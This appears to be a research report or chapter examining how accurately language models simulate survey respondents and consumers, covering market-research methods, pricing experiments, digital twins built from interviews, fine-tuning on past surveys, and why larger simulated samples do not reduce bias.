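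On a combined measure of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81. A statistical program with no language model, which copied the patterns in other employees' answers, scored 0.82. The real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89.

Simulated people can also be too logical. In a task from Chidichimo and colleagues, people said how strongly they would believe a claim if 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of scientists agreed with it. Nearly half lowered their belief at least once as agreement rose, but no simulated person did. But a model that is consistent in one way may be inconsistent in another. Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for people, yet it endorsed opposite descriptions of the same person more than twice as often as people did.

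### Do larger models do better?

In each of five model families that Wang and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real differences between groups. The best models still reproduced only about 60 percent of these differences, compared with 82 percent for a statistical model fitted to human answers.

Stereotyping doesn't shrink in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied answers to demographics more tightly than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and that the larger Llama usually did so more than the smaller one. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme model in the table above. That comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all the questions in one reply, so its earlier answers could influence later ones, while the other two models answered each question separately.

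*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested how well eleven GPT and Claude models estimate the survey answers of 20 groups. It measured accuracy as the number of real group members whose answers would be equally informative. GPT-6 Luna's estimates were worth 6 people and Claude Fable 5.2's were worth 27. A random sample of 27 typically misses an evenly divided group's true percentage by almost 10 points. Using the survey's overall result as the estimate for every group was worth 15 people. For broad groups such as men and women, whose views are usually close to the average, the overall result was worth 179 people and the best model's estimates were worth 34.

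## Market research on products, brands and prices

Companies pay for market research mainly on questions they can't answer from their own records. A toothpaste maker knows how its current products sell, so it surveys people about products it hasn't launched, prices it hasn't charged and customers it hasn't reached. Language models' training data also contain the least information on these questions. Nobody has reviewed an unlaunched product, few people write about a small regional brand, and hardly any text shows what a narrow group, such as retired people with sensitive gums, would pay for a new mouthwash.

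Most new products, however, resemble existing ones. A new scented body wash is similar to many that people already discuss online, and the researcher can describe its unusual features in the prompt. A model may therefore predict some reactions to it from reactions to similar products, much as GPT-4 predicted the results of unpublished experiments.

### Turning written reactions into ratings

The strongest evidence for simulated consumers comes from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the personal care company Colgate-Palmolive. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) used 57 surveys, each about one hypothetical product. Across these surveys, 9,300 Americans had read a product description and rated how likely they were to buy the product, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). GPT-4o and Gemini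 2.0 Flash then answered for the same people, given the same description and whatever the surveys recorded about each person's age, sex, income and other traits.

When the researchers asked for a number, the models nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. The researchers therefore had the models reply in words and converted the words into ratings. They call this semantic similarity rating:

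1. The model writes a short reply, such as "I'd probably buy it."
2. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, processes the reply. It also processes five reference statements, one for each rating, which range from an unlikely purchase to a likely one.
3. A program measures how similar the reply's numbers are to those of each reference statement.
4. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, then scales the results to add up to 100 percent.
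5. It repeats this with six sets of reference statements and averages the results.

Here is an invented example for one reply and one set of statements:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| After subtracting the lowest | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Share of the reply | 0% | 9% | 23% | 41% | 27% |

The reply counts mostly as a 4 and partly as a 5 or a 3, for an average rating of about 3.9. Without the subtraction, each rating would get between 17 and 23 percent of the weight, because sentences about buying things all have similar embeddings.

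The next table gives the main results. The middle column measures how closely the distribution of simulated ratings matched the human one. It is 1 minus the largest gap, at any rating, between the share of people and the share of personas who gave that rating or lower, so 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how well the simulation reproduced people's preferences among the products.

| | Match of rating distributions | Share of retest correlation |
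|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, numbers | 0.26 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, written replies | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini, written replies | 0.80 | 91% |
| Gemini, written replies, no personal traits | 0.91 | 16% |

### What "90 percent of test–retest reliability" means

The headline figure of 90 percent compares the simulation with a repeat of the human survey. Maier and colleagues randomly split each survey's participants into two halves and calculated each product's average rating in each half. The correlation between the halves across all 57 products estimates how well a repeat survey would agree with the first. They correlated the simulated averages with those of one human half and divided the result by the correlation between the human halves. If the two halves correlate at 0.80 and the simulation correlates with one of them at 0.72, the score is 0.72/0.80, or 90 percent.

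With all participants included, GPT-4o's averages had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ones, so they accounted for about half of the variation between products. For averages that follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that the simulation and the survey agree on which of two random products is more appealing with a probability of

½ + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.72, that is 76 percent, where a coin toss would agree 50 percent of the time.

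Maier and colleagues treat the retest correlation as the highest attainable, but a simulation could in principle exceed it. The averages in each half of the human sample depend partly on who happened to take part, while a simulation that gave every product's true average would have no such noise. If the halves correlate at 0.80, that simulation would correlate with either half at √0.80, or about 0.89, which is 112 percent of the retest correlation. A score of 90 percent would then be 22 points below the maximum rather than 10.

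The score also doesn't measure how well the simulation predicts sales. The products were hypothetical, so respondents could say they would buy one without having to spend any money. Nearly every product's average human rating was close to 4. A simulation with a score of 100 percent would reproduce the survey as well as a second survey would, including any tendency of respondents to be too polite. The models' averages varied more between products than the human averages did. Maier and colleagues suggest that this wider spread could help companies tell good ideas from bad ones, but there are no sales figures to check this against, and the spread could equally be exaggerated.

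### A realistic panel that can't choose between products

In one experiment, Maier and colleagues left all personal traits out of Gemini's prompt. The ratings then looked more human, with plenty of 4s and 5s and an average close to the human one, but their correlation with human averages across products fell to 0.14. With a correlation that low, the simulation would rank two products in the same order as the human survey only 55 percent of the time. A company that checked only whether the ratings looked realistic would have chosen this panel over the one with personal traits, which could rank its products.

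The paper's main text reports a score of 50 percent for this experiment, using the best of the six sets of reference statements. Averaging all six sets gives the 16 percent in the table. A company with a new product couldn't know which set is best without human answers. When Gemini rated its own written replies instead, the score was 64 percent, so the replies contained information about the products that the similarity calculation lost.

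Maier and colleagues also wrote and adjusted the reference statements by hand for these 57 surveys and chose the two models after trying others. They acknowledge that the statements may not work as well on other surveys. They attribute their success partly to the large amount of online discussion about oral care, and warn that the method can't produce valid preferences on topics with little training data.

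The models did use the product descriptions. A standard statistical program was trained on half of the surveys, using only each product's category, price tier and source along with the participants' traits. It scored 65 percent on the other half, while GPT-4o's written replies scored 88 percent on the same test. The program had only 28 products to learn from, though.

Seven of the nine authors work for PyMC Labs, which gains if companies want help with such simulations, and two work for Colgate-Palmolive, which would save money on surveys. The authors published their code, so others can test the method on their own data.

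In *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the written-reply method on soft drinks, using GPT-4o and 461 American buyers. They assigned each reply the single closest rating instead of spreading it over several. The resulting ratings were more varied than those GPT-4o gave directly as numbers, but still too positive and too alike. When GPT-4o gave numbers directly, it overrated famous brands such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi more than lesser-known ones such as Moxie. Having more text about a brand thus didn't make the ratings more accurate, perhaps because much of that text is advertising or praise.

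### What a price tells the model about everything else

More text about a product can't solve one problem with pricing questions. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, chose 40 of Walmart's top-selling products, mostly groceries. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each one at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and put similar questions to about 1,000 Americans. People's purchases fell steadily as the price rose, but simulated purchases first rose and then fell, even with the price of zero left out.

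The prompt gave a price but left out the shop, the prices of other brands and most other details. Gui and Toubia had the model fill in some of these details. When the price in the prompt was higher, the model gave a higher price for a competing product, a higher price at the customer's last purchase and a longer time until the product expired. Such links are realistic, since an expensive shop charges more for everything. But a company that wants to know the effect of raising its own price needs everything else to stay the same.

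Suppose a jar of coffee and its main rival both cost $10, and half of a shop's customers buy the jar. That share falls by 10 percentage points for every dollar the jar costs more than the rival. The shop considers charging $12 for the jar. The model treats the higher price as a sign of a more expensive shop and fills in a rival price of $11.50.

| | Jar | Rival | Customers who buy the jar | Revenue per 100 customers |
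|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10 | $10 | 50% | $500 |
| Real price rise | $12 | $10 | 30% | $360 |
| Simulated price rise | $12 | $11.50 | 45% | $540 |

The simulation predicts that revenue will rise by 8 percent, but it actually falls by 28 percent. The simulated effect of each extra dollar combines the effect of the jar's price with that of the rival's, which rises by 75 cents:

−10 + 10 × 0.75 = −2.5 percentage points

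If the model raised the rival's price by more than a dollar for each dollar added to the jar's price, simulated sales of the jar would rise with its price, as they did in the first part of GPT-4o mini's curve.

Gui and Toubia describe this as an ambiguous prompt. "The price is $12" could mean that the customer happens to be in a shop that charges $12, or that someone has just changed the price to $12. In causal inference notation, the two questions are P(buy | price = 12) and P(buy | do(price = 12)). They have different answers, so no single reply can be correct for both. A more capable model might guess the intended meaning correctly more often, but the prompt still wouldn't specify it.

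### Adding context and revealing the experiment

Describing the context in more detail has had mixed results as a remedy. Adding demographic traits improved the simulated demand curve but didn't fix it. When Gui and Toubia also stated the competing product's price in a test with Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price, and many prefer one brand. In another test, the researchers gradually expanded each persona from 14 traits to 30, with details such as personality and attitudes to spending. The error fell at first and then rose, probably because the model gave too much weight to details that people would ignore in a shop.

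They had more success when they told the model about the experiment. The revised prompt explained that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer would see only one price. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent. But the revised prompt also told the model to act as an expert in predicting customer behavior instead of as a customer, so the explanation of the random price may not be the only cause of the improvement.

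The revised prompt reduced GPT-4o mini's average error in purchase rates, compared with human respondents, from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still too large a gap to set prices by. Training the model on human answers about other groups of products, while keeping the revised prompt, reduced the error to 11 points, so the human answers helped far more than the new wording.

### Willingness to pay for new features

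Companies often want to know how much a feature is worth to customers. In conjoint analysis, a common method for finding out, people repeatedly choose between products that differ in price and several features. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature and each extra dollar changes a product's appeal. The willingness to pay for a feature is

−(effect of the feature) / (effect of one dollar)

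Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, had OpenAI models choose between products. The researchers estimated the value of features instead of whole products because a model might repeat a product's list price from its training data. In a pilot study with an early model, fluoride raised a toothpaste's appeal by 1.647 units and each extra dollar in price lowered it by 0.484, so fluoride was worth 1.647/0.484, or $3.40. A study of real people had put it at $3.27.

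The match wasn't always this close, even for a feature as familiar as fluoride. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a value of $4.42 for fluoride in the same test, and $8.20 after the researchers added flavours to the options and made other changes to the prompt. About 300 people who made similar choices valued fluoride at $2.60, and the extra flavours hardly changed what people would pay for it.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was sometimes wrong about whether people would like features that didn't yet exist. Its choices implied that customers would pay extra for toothpaste that tasted of pancakes or cucumber, but people disliked both and would have needed a discount of about $7 to accept the pancake flavour. Its choices also implied that a projector built into a laptop was worth $1,074 to customers, almost three times the human figure. GPT-4o's figure was $333, close to the human one, so a newer model could get at least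 one new feature about right without human data.

Answers about familiar products could be wrong too. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers favored Microsoft's Surface laptop over Apple's MacBook, while people preferred the MacBook. Two of the three researchers work for Microsoft, but that is no reason to doubt the comparison, because its result was unfavorable to the model.

The errors were worst for groups of customers. The table compares people with household incomes below $50,000 and above $150,000 in the laptop study.

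| | People, lower income | People, higher income | Model, lower income | Model, higher income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a gigabyte of memory | $17.80 | $19.40 | −$4.40 | $99.60 |
| Chose not to buy | 49% | 47% | 95% | 34% |

Income made almost no difference to people's answers to these questions, but it dominated the simulated ones. The simulated high earners were even more likely to choose a laptop if it cost more. When a higher price makes a choice more likely, the formula no longer gives a meaningful willingness to pay, so the $99.60 can't be a useful estimate.

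Brand and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on human choices from a related survey. After training on ordinary toothpaste flavours, the model correctly showed that customers would dislike pancake and cucumber, though it put the pancake discount at only $2.40. Training on ordinary laptops brought its valuation of the projector close to the human one. But when they trained it on laptops and asked about tablets, most estimates got worse. Even after training, the model didn't reproduce differences between groups of customers.

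They argue that hallucination isn't critical here because they ask the model to make choices, not to state facts. But the choices together, like simulated opinions in a poll, imply a factual claim. Here the claim is about what customers will pay, and it can be false.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Brand and colleagues called the estimates "realistic and comparable" to human ones. In an April 2026 revision, they describe the estimates as sometimes comparable but often inaccurate, and recommend using models to supplement human studies, not replace them.

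### Maps of similar brands

Marketers also draw perceptual maps, which place brands close together if people see them as similar. In *Determining the Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Perceptual Analysis*, Li, Castelo and colleagues (2024) made such maps from a model's answers. They had the model complete sentences about which car brands a given brand is similar to, and counted the brands it named. In more than 75 percent of comparisons, the model's answers and a human survey agreed on which of two brands was more similar to a third.

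Two random maps would agree about half of the time, so this result is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The car study covered 21 major brands, including Ford, Toyota and BMW, that people have written a great deal about. Reviewers and car magazines also discuss the similarity between brands directly, unlike the share of buyers who would accept a new price. Li and colleagues recommend the method only for some product categories.

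Samoylov (2023), in *Can you make perceptual maps from fake data?*, tried it on less prominent brands for Conjointly, a company that sells survey software. He surveyed 465 New Zealanders about 12 teams in Super Rugby, a professional league, and 157 Australians about nine café chains. The table shows how often each model's answer matched that of the people surveyed on which brand was most similar to a given one.

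| | Rugby teams | Café chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 44% |

Samoylov concludes that the models became less reliable on cafés because their training data contained less about them. GPT-4's results fit this explanation, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on cafés than on rugby. All three models also did better on cafés when he compared the least similar brands. With only nine chains, each one changes the result by 11 points, so the comparison can't show whether his explanation is right.

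Samoylov found that the rugby maps looked convincing but mostly grouped teams by country. He made up answers using only the teams' countries, and these matched people's choices 42 percent of the time, more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers did. A map can therefore look right because it reflects one obvious fact, even if it shows nothing else about how fans see the teams.

### Famous coffee and invented drinks

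Morris and Leff (2025), in *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, compared familiar and new products in one Verasight survey. They asked 1,519 American adults about coffee, then had GPT-5 answer for personas with the same demographic traits. The average error was 19.8 percentage points. The table shows some of the results in percent.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard of Starbucks | 91 | 100 |
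| Have heard of Dunkin' | 87 | 100 |
| Bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year | 47 | 92 |
| Drink coffee at least once a day | 56 | 91 |
| Never drink coffee | 17 | 0 |

The model overstated awareness of Peet's, a smaller chain, by 25.5 points, compared with 9 for Starbucks and 13 for Dunkin'. This fits the idea that models do worse on less famous brands. But the largest error in the table, 45 points, was in how many people buy from Dunkin', one of the country's best-known chains. Even when a lot has been written about a chain, the text can leave out how many people never go there.

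Morris and Leff also invented six autumn drinks and asked which one people would most like to buy. People's preferences were spread out, with four drinks each getting between 18 and 21 percent. GPT-5 chose "Autumn Ember", a pumpkin latte with a toasted marshmallow topping, for 66 percent of personas.

No training data could contain sales of these drinks, but that may not be the main cause of the error. As with the zoning question, asking for one answer per persona may have turned a small preference into a near-unanimous one. The same effect would turn 91 percent awareness of Starbucks into 100 percent. Adding each person's coffee habits to the persona reduced the average error on the invented drinks from 18 to 11 points. (Morris and Leff call this a reduction of exactly 50 percent, but it is 39 percent.)

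Even with those habits included, GPT-5 understated how many people would recommend each of four coffee brands. The usual measure is the net promoter score, the percentage of people who give a 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the percentage who give 6 or less. A simulation can understate this score and also make average ratings too positive, the error Kaiser and colleagues found with soft drinks. If half of people give a brand 10 and half give it 3, the average is 6.5 and the net promoter score is 0. If 90 percent of personas give it 7 and the rest give it 6, the average is higher, at 6.9, but the net promoter score is −10. Too little variety among personas can therefore make a brand's average rating too high and its net promoter score too low.

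### Wrong decisions and commercial use

Companies use survey results to decide which customers to advertise to. In their July 2026 benchmark of attitude surveys, Chen and colleagues checked whether simulated answers identified the group in which an attitude was most common. Answers simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the wrong group in 50 percent of American cases and 72 percent of international ones.

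The harm from such a mistake depends on how much the groups differ. If a company advertises to a group in which 30 percent of people want its product, and the best group had 32 percent, it loses little. If the figures are 15 and 45 percent, it reaches only a third of the interested customers it could have reached with the same number of advertisements. The benchmark covered social attitudes and values, not products, so the error rate for shoppers could be higher or lower.

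Maier and colleagues suggest that companies first screen ideas with simulated consumers and then test the most promising ones on people. The human test would catch many bad ideas that scored well in the simulation. But the company wouldn't discover that it had rejected a good idea unless it also tested some of the rejected ideas on people.

Several firms already sell simulated consumers. Gui and Toubia name Synthetic Users and Evidenza, and Morris and Leff mention that Qualtrics, a large survey company, has begun to offer simulated answers to supplement or replace human ones. Lee (2026) writes in *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers?* that many marketing teams are testing the method, although the leading models Lee examined consistently failed to reproduce key patterns in human decisions.

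Figures on adoption often come from companies with something to sell. In a 2025 survey by Ali Henriques and colleagues at Qualtrics, 89 percent of market researchers were using AI tools regularly or experimentally. That figure covers any AI tool, including ones that summarise interviews with real customers, so the share who use simulated respondents could be much smaller.

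## Giving the model the missing information

A company that gets poor answers when it simulates customers from their age and income can give the model more information. The easiest way is to put text in the prompt, such as news reports or some real people's answers. Fine-tuning a model on old surveys takes thousands of answered questions, and building a digital twin of a person can take hours of that person's time. The extra data are useful for a new product or a congestion charge only if they improve answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

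### News, examples and personal details in the prompt

In their 2026 study of digital twins, Morris and colleagues had GPT-5.4 estimate the probability that each of 1,000 simulated Americans would give each answer to 16 questions. When they added current news and an estimate of national opinion to the prompt, most results got much worse. The simulated people's answers all moved towards the national estimate and became much less varied. Leaving the estimate out of the prompt and shifting everyone's probabilities partway towards it afterwards worked better, and kept the differences between people.

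News reports can also lack the information the model needs. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on a question about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026, after the model's training. The question described the strike and the capture of President Maduro, then asked how much people had heard about it. The model therefore had the main facts but no data on how many Americans had followed the story, and an ordinary news report wouldn't contain that either.

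The most helpful change was instructing the model to reason step by step about each person's party, past vote and news habits. This reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points without adding any information.

In Verasight's first test, giving the model real answers to the same question made its predictions worse, though such answers should be more useful than news. Morris put 50 randomly chosen people and their answers in the prompt before each prediction. The average error rose from 4 to 6 points, and the correlation between simulated and human subgroup results fell from 0.93 to 0.81. One possible reason is that 50 people are too small a sample. If opinion is evenly divided, a percentage from 50 random people is typically off by about 7 points, so a model that copied their proportions could make a fairly accurate estimate worse.

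In Verasight's second report, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), the researchers gave the model more information about the simulated people themselves. Starting with the best setup from the first test, they added step-by-step reasoning and records of whether each of 1,500 people had voted in 2024, then switched to GPT-5, and finally included each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs.

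All three richer versions were less accurate than the original on Trump's approval rating, and the one with the most data was the least accurate. But that version did best on voting intentions for Congress, coming within one point of the human survey. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status, the error was still 11.3 points. A researcher who chose a version by checking it against an election would therefore have chosen the worst one for presidential approval.

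A person's own writing doesn't reliably help either. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models complete a personality questionnaire as each person. The posts reduced GPT-4's average error on openness to new experiences from 0.58 to 0.50 on a five-point scale, but two small models given no posts had an error of 0.47. GPT-4's error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open quarter. It seems to have rated nearly everyone as fairly open, which is true of most people in this group.

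Researchers can also invent personal details for each persona. In a study by Bang and colleagues, backstories made personas less consistent when they answered the same question twice. Giving each persona fixed traits worked better, such as how interested it is in politics and which issues it disagrees with its party on. With these traits, Qwen's consistency reached 95 percent of the human level, and its opinions were linked to each other about as realistically as with backstories. But the method then adjusts the answers to match human percentages for each question, so it can't estimate those percentages for a new question.

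### Fine-tuning on past surveys

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. Each training example consisted of a question, a group such as people living in the South, and the percentage of that group who gave each answer. If p(k) is the human share for answer k and q(k) is the model's probability for it, training reduces

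Σ p(k) × log(p(k)/q(k)), summed over all answers.

This is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the model gives a popular answer very little probability. The model therefore learns the whole spread of opinion in a group, not only its most common answer.

The researchers tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions, many on topics absent from the training set, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Their score measures how many simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones, and how far. A lower score means a closer match. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

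| | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Five similar questions with results in the prompt | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| Group description only | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Repeat sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning reduced the error by about a third on the Pew questions and by 40 percent on the General Social Survey, while examples in the prompt increased it. The remaining error was about three times that of a repeat human sample.

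The improvement also carried over to new groups. The training data had no results by age, but fine-tuning a smaller model closed about 45 percent of the gap between prompting and a repeat human sample for age groups, compared with about 47 percent for groups in the training data. The models probably learned general patterns that hold for many new questions, such as how much Americans tend to disagree and which groups tend to think alike.

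As in Kim and Lee's test, the models may have learned some published results before fine-tuning. Recall alone can't easily explain the improvement, since the same model did worse before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning may have made memorized results easier to retrieve.

More survey data would improve the models only slowly. A quarter of the training set produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement from the full set. Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their models, Mistral 7B, would need 25 times as much data, or roughly 80,000 questions, to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07.

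Newer general models may also reduce the advantage of special training. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a small system trained without interviews or individual records. On unseen questions from survey series used in its training, 4.5 percent of its answers would have to change to match the human results, compared with 5.6 percent when repeating the national figure. On new questions, its error was 4.7 percent, while Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, with only a few examples in the prompt, had errors of 3.7 and 3.3 percent.

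### Twins built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected far more information about each person. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories, work, health and political views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

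The repeat matters because people don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a woman says that the government spends too little on education, then says two weeks later that it spends about the right amount. If her twin's answer is "about right", it counts as wrong, even though it matches her second answer. Park and colleagues therefore divided the share of a person's original answers that the twin matched by the share that the person repeated. If a person repeats 80 of 100 answers and the twin matches 68 of the originals, the normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85 percent.

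An early version of the study reported 85 percent for the interview twins, which became its best-known result. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this is a normalised figure, not the share of answers the twins got right. The table shows results from the current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the prompted twins. The last two columns are calculated from the first. The final column rates each method on a scale where 0 percent is equivalent to always giving the most common answer and 100 percent is equivalent to matching people's own consistency.

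| Information used | Answers matched | Normalised | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Both, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

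Giving everyone the same answer already gets a normalised accuracy of 75 percent, so 87 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The last column is a better guide, and it shows that the interviews still helped a great deal. The fine-tuned model (Qwen3.5-27B) had an advantage because it was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was predicting, and those answers wouldn't be available for a new question.

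Normalised accuracy can exceed 100 percent, as can Maier and colleagues' score for simulated shoppers. If a person chooses "too little" 80 percent of the time, two of their answers will match only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always says "too little" will match the person's answer 80 percent of the time, so it scores 80/68, or 118 percent.

The added data also made the spread of answers across the whole sample more realistic, raising it from 70 percent of the human spread with demographic traits alone to 87 percent with interviews and survey answers. After collecting the data, three of the researchers founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour.

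### Twins on less familiar questions

The largest public test of consumer twins gave less encouraging results. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes the test's data, which come from 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions over about two and a half hours. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and responses to prices. In an initial test, twins built from these answers had a normalised accuracy of 88 percent, but the researchers didn't compare them with twins built only from demographic traits.

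Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and the sharing of false news, and measured 164 outcomes. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, where distance is a fraction of the scale's length. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

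| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Adding the 500 answers hardly made the twins more accurate than using demographic traits alone, but it made them somewhat better at distinguishing between people. Suppose two people with the same demographic traits give ratings of 2 and 4. Twins based only on those traits might both predict 3, while twins with all the data might predict 3 and 5. Each twin is still off by one point, but the second pair is in the right order. That could help a company choose whom to contact first, but not estimate how many people want its product.

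GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original answers did no better overall. The twins also varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In a classic experiment, they strongly favoured whichever option was preselected, as people do, but they did not reproduce this effect in a new experiment. The classic result is published, so the twins may have relied on what the model had learned about it.

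For Verasight's 2026 twins, Morris and colleagues instead took 1,000 people from census records and estimated their party, ideology and past vote from about 15,000 earlier interviews. Those interviews would cost roughly $65,000 to $70,000 to collect. The average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points, but it was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, because the model made each party's views too evenly divided. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 twins reduced the overall error by only 0.1 points.

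### When earlier answers help

These results conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues' model could use a person's answers to other General Social Survey questions to predict their answer to each one. For example, to predict someone's view of sex before marriage, it could use their view of sex between teenagers. Peng and colleagues' twins were given answers about personality and reasoning, which reveal much less about what someone thinks of hiring algorithms. Differences between the models and accuracy measures may also explain some of the gap.

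Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate how often 200 interview transcripts revealed the answers to survey questions. It judged that the transcripts stated the answers to 10.5 percent of the questions and stated or implied the answers to 41.4 percent. For example, one participant had been on disability for 17 years, which implied that they probably had no supervisor at work. Interviews improved accuracy over demographic traits by 9 percentage points overall, and by about 5 points even on questions whose answers the transcripts neither stated nor implied. That suggests an improvement of roughly 15 points on the other questions.

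The interviews had even less to do with the money games, and the transcripts gave a basis for predicting someone's choice in only 5.5 percent of cases. The added information didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic traits and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice every time gave an error of 0.28.

A Dutch study, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern when it used people's earlier answers to predict later ones. For each new question, a program searched a person's history for the most similar questions and added those answers to the prompt. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of people's answers. This rose to 50.7 percent with background traits and 53.1 percent with a summary of past answers and the search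 results. Answers about family, politics and religion were easier to predict than those about leisure or personality, which remained difficult unless the history contained closely related answers.

A simple formula shows how much the connection matters. If a prediction has a correlation of r with people's real answers, the best linear adjustment can reduce its typical error to

√(1 − r²)

times the standard deviation of the answers. At Peng and colleagues' average correlation of 0.20, that is 98 percent, so the twins barely narrow the range of likely answers. For Trump's approval, Morris and colleagues say that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95 percent of the variation (r² = 0.95). The typical error could then fall to about 22 percent of the standard deviation.

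For the congestion charge, interviews could show which residents drive to work and so are more likely to oppose it. But if nobody interviewed had talked about paying to drive or anything similar, the overall level of support would still be uncertain.

### Marking the answers that remain guesses

There is little evidence that giving a model more data makes it abstain on questions the data don't cover. Verasight's 2026 twins gave more don't-know answers than earlier twins, partly because the prompt specified how many to expect, from 2–5 percent on presidential approval to 18–35 percent on obscure policies. Those rates reflect how often people have no opinion rather than how often the model lacks information.

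Estimates close to 50/50 don't reliably signal missing information either. Suh and colleagues' models give a probability for each answer, but a probability of 50 percent could mean that a group is evenly divided or that the model has too little information to predict the group's answers. A pollster would need a separate measure of uncertainty to tell these cases apart.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a system in which a person's twin answers a survey question only if the model gives its chosen answer a probability above 75 percent. Otherwise, the real person answers. This could save people time on predictable questions, but a high probability may only mean that the model is relying on a stereotype. The system also needs the real person to be available.

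Morris and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on relevant survey data might reduce the remaining errors. But fine-tuning for a new event would require surveying people about it first, which is the work the simulation was supposed to replace.

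## Checking and correcting simulated answers with human ones

A pollster who has to survey people about a new event might still hope to survey fewer of them by supplementing their answers with simulated ones. This can work only if the pollster uses the human answers to correct the simulated ones, because generating more simulated answers doesn't make them less biased.

### Ten thousand answers with the same bias

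For a share p from n random answers, a poll's margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Bias is a consistent gap between the answers and the truth, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Suppose 40 percent of a city's residents would accept a congestion charge, but a model's simulated residents accept it 60 percent of the time. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) uses the same two percentages to show how a growing simulated sample converges on the wrong answer. The table assumes that each simulated sample comes out at exactly 60 percent. The typical error in the last column combines the 20-point bias with chance.

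| Simulated answers | Margin of error | Reported range | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21.5 points | 38.5–81.5% | 22.8 points |
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 50.4–69.6% | 20.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | 57.0–63.0% | 20.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 59.0–61.0% | 20.0 points |

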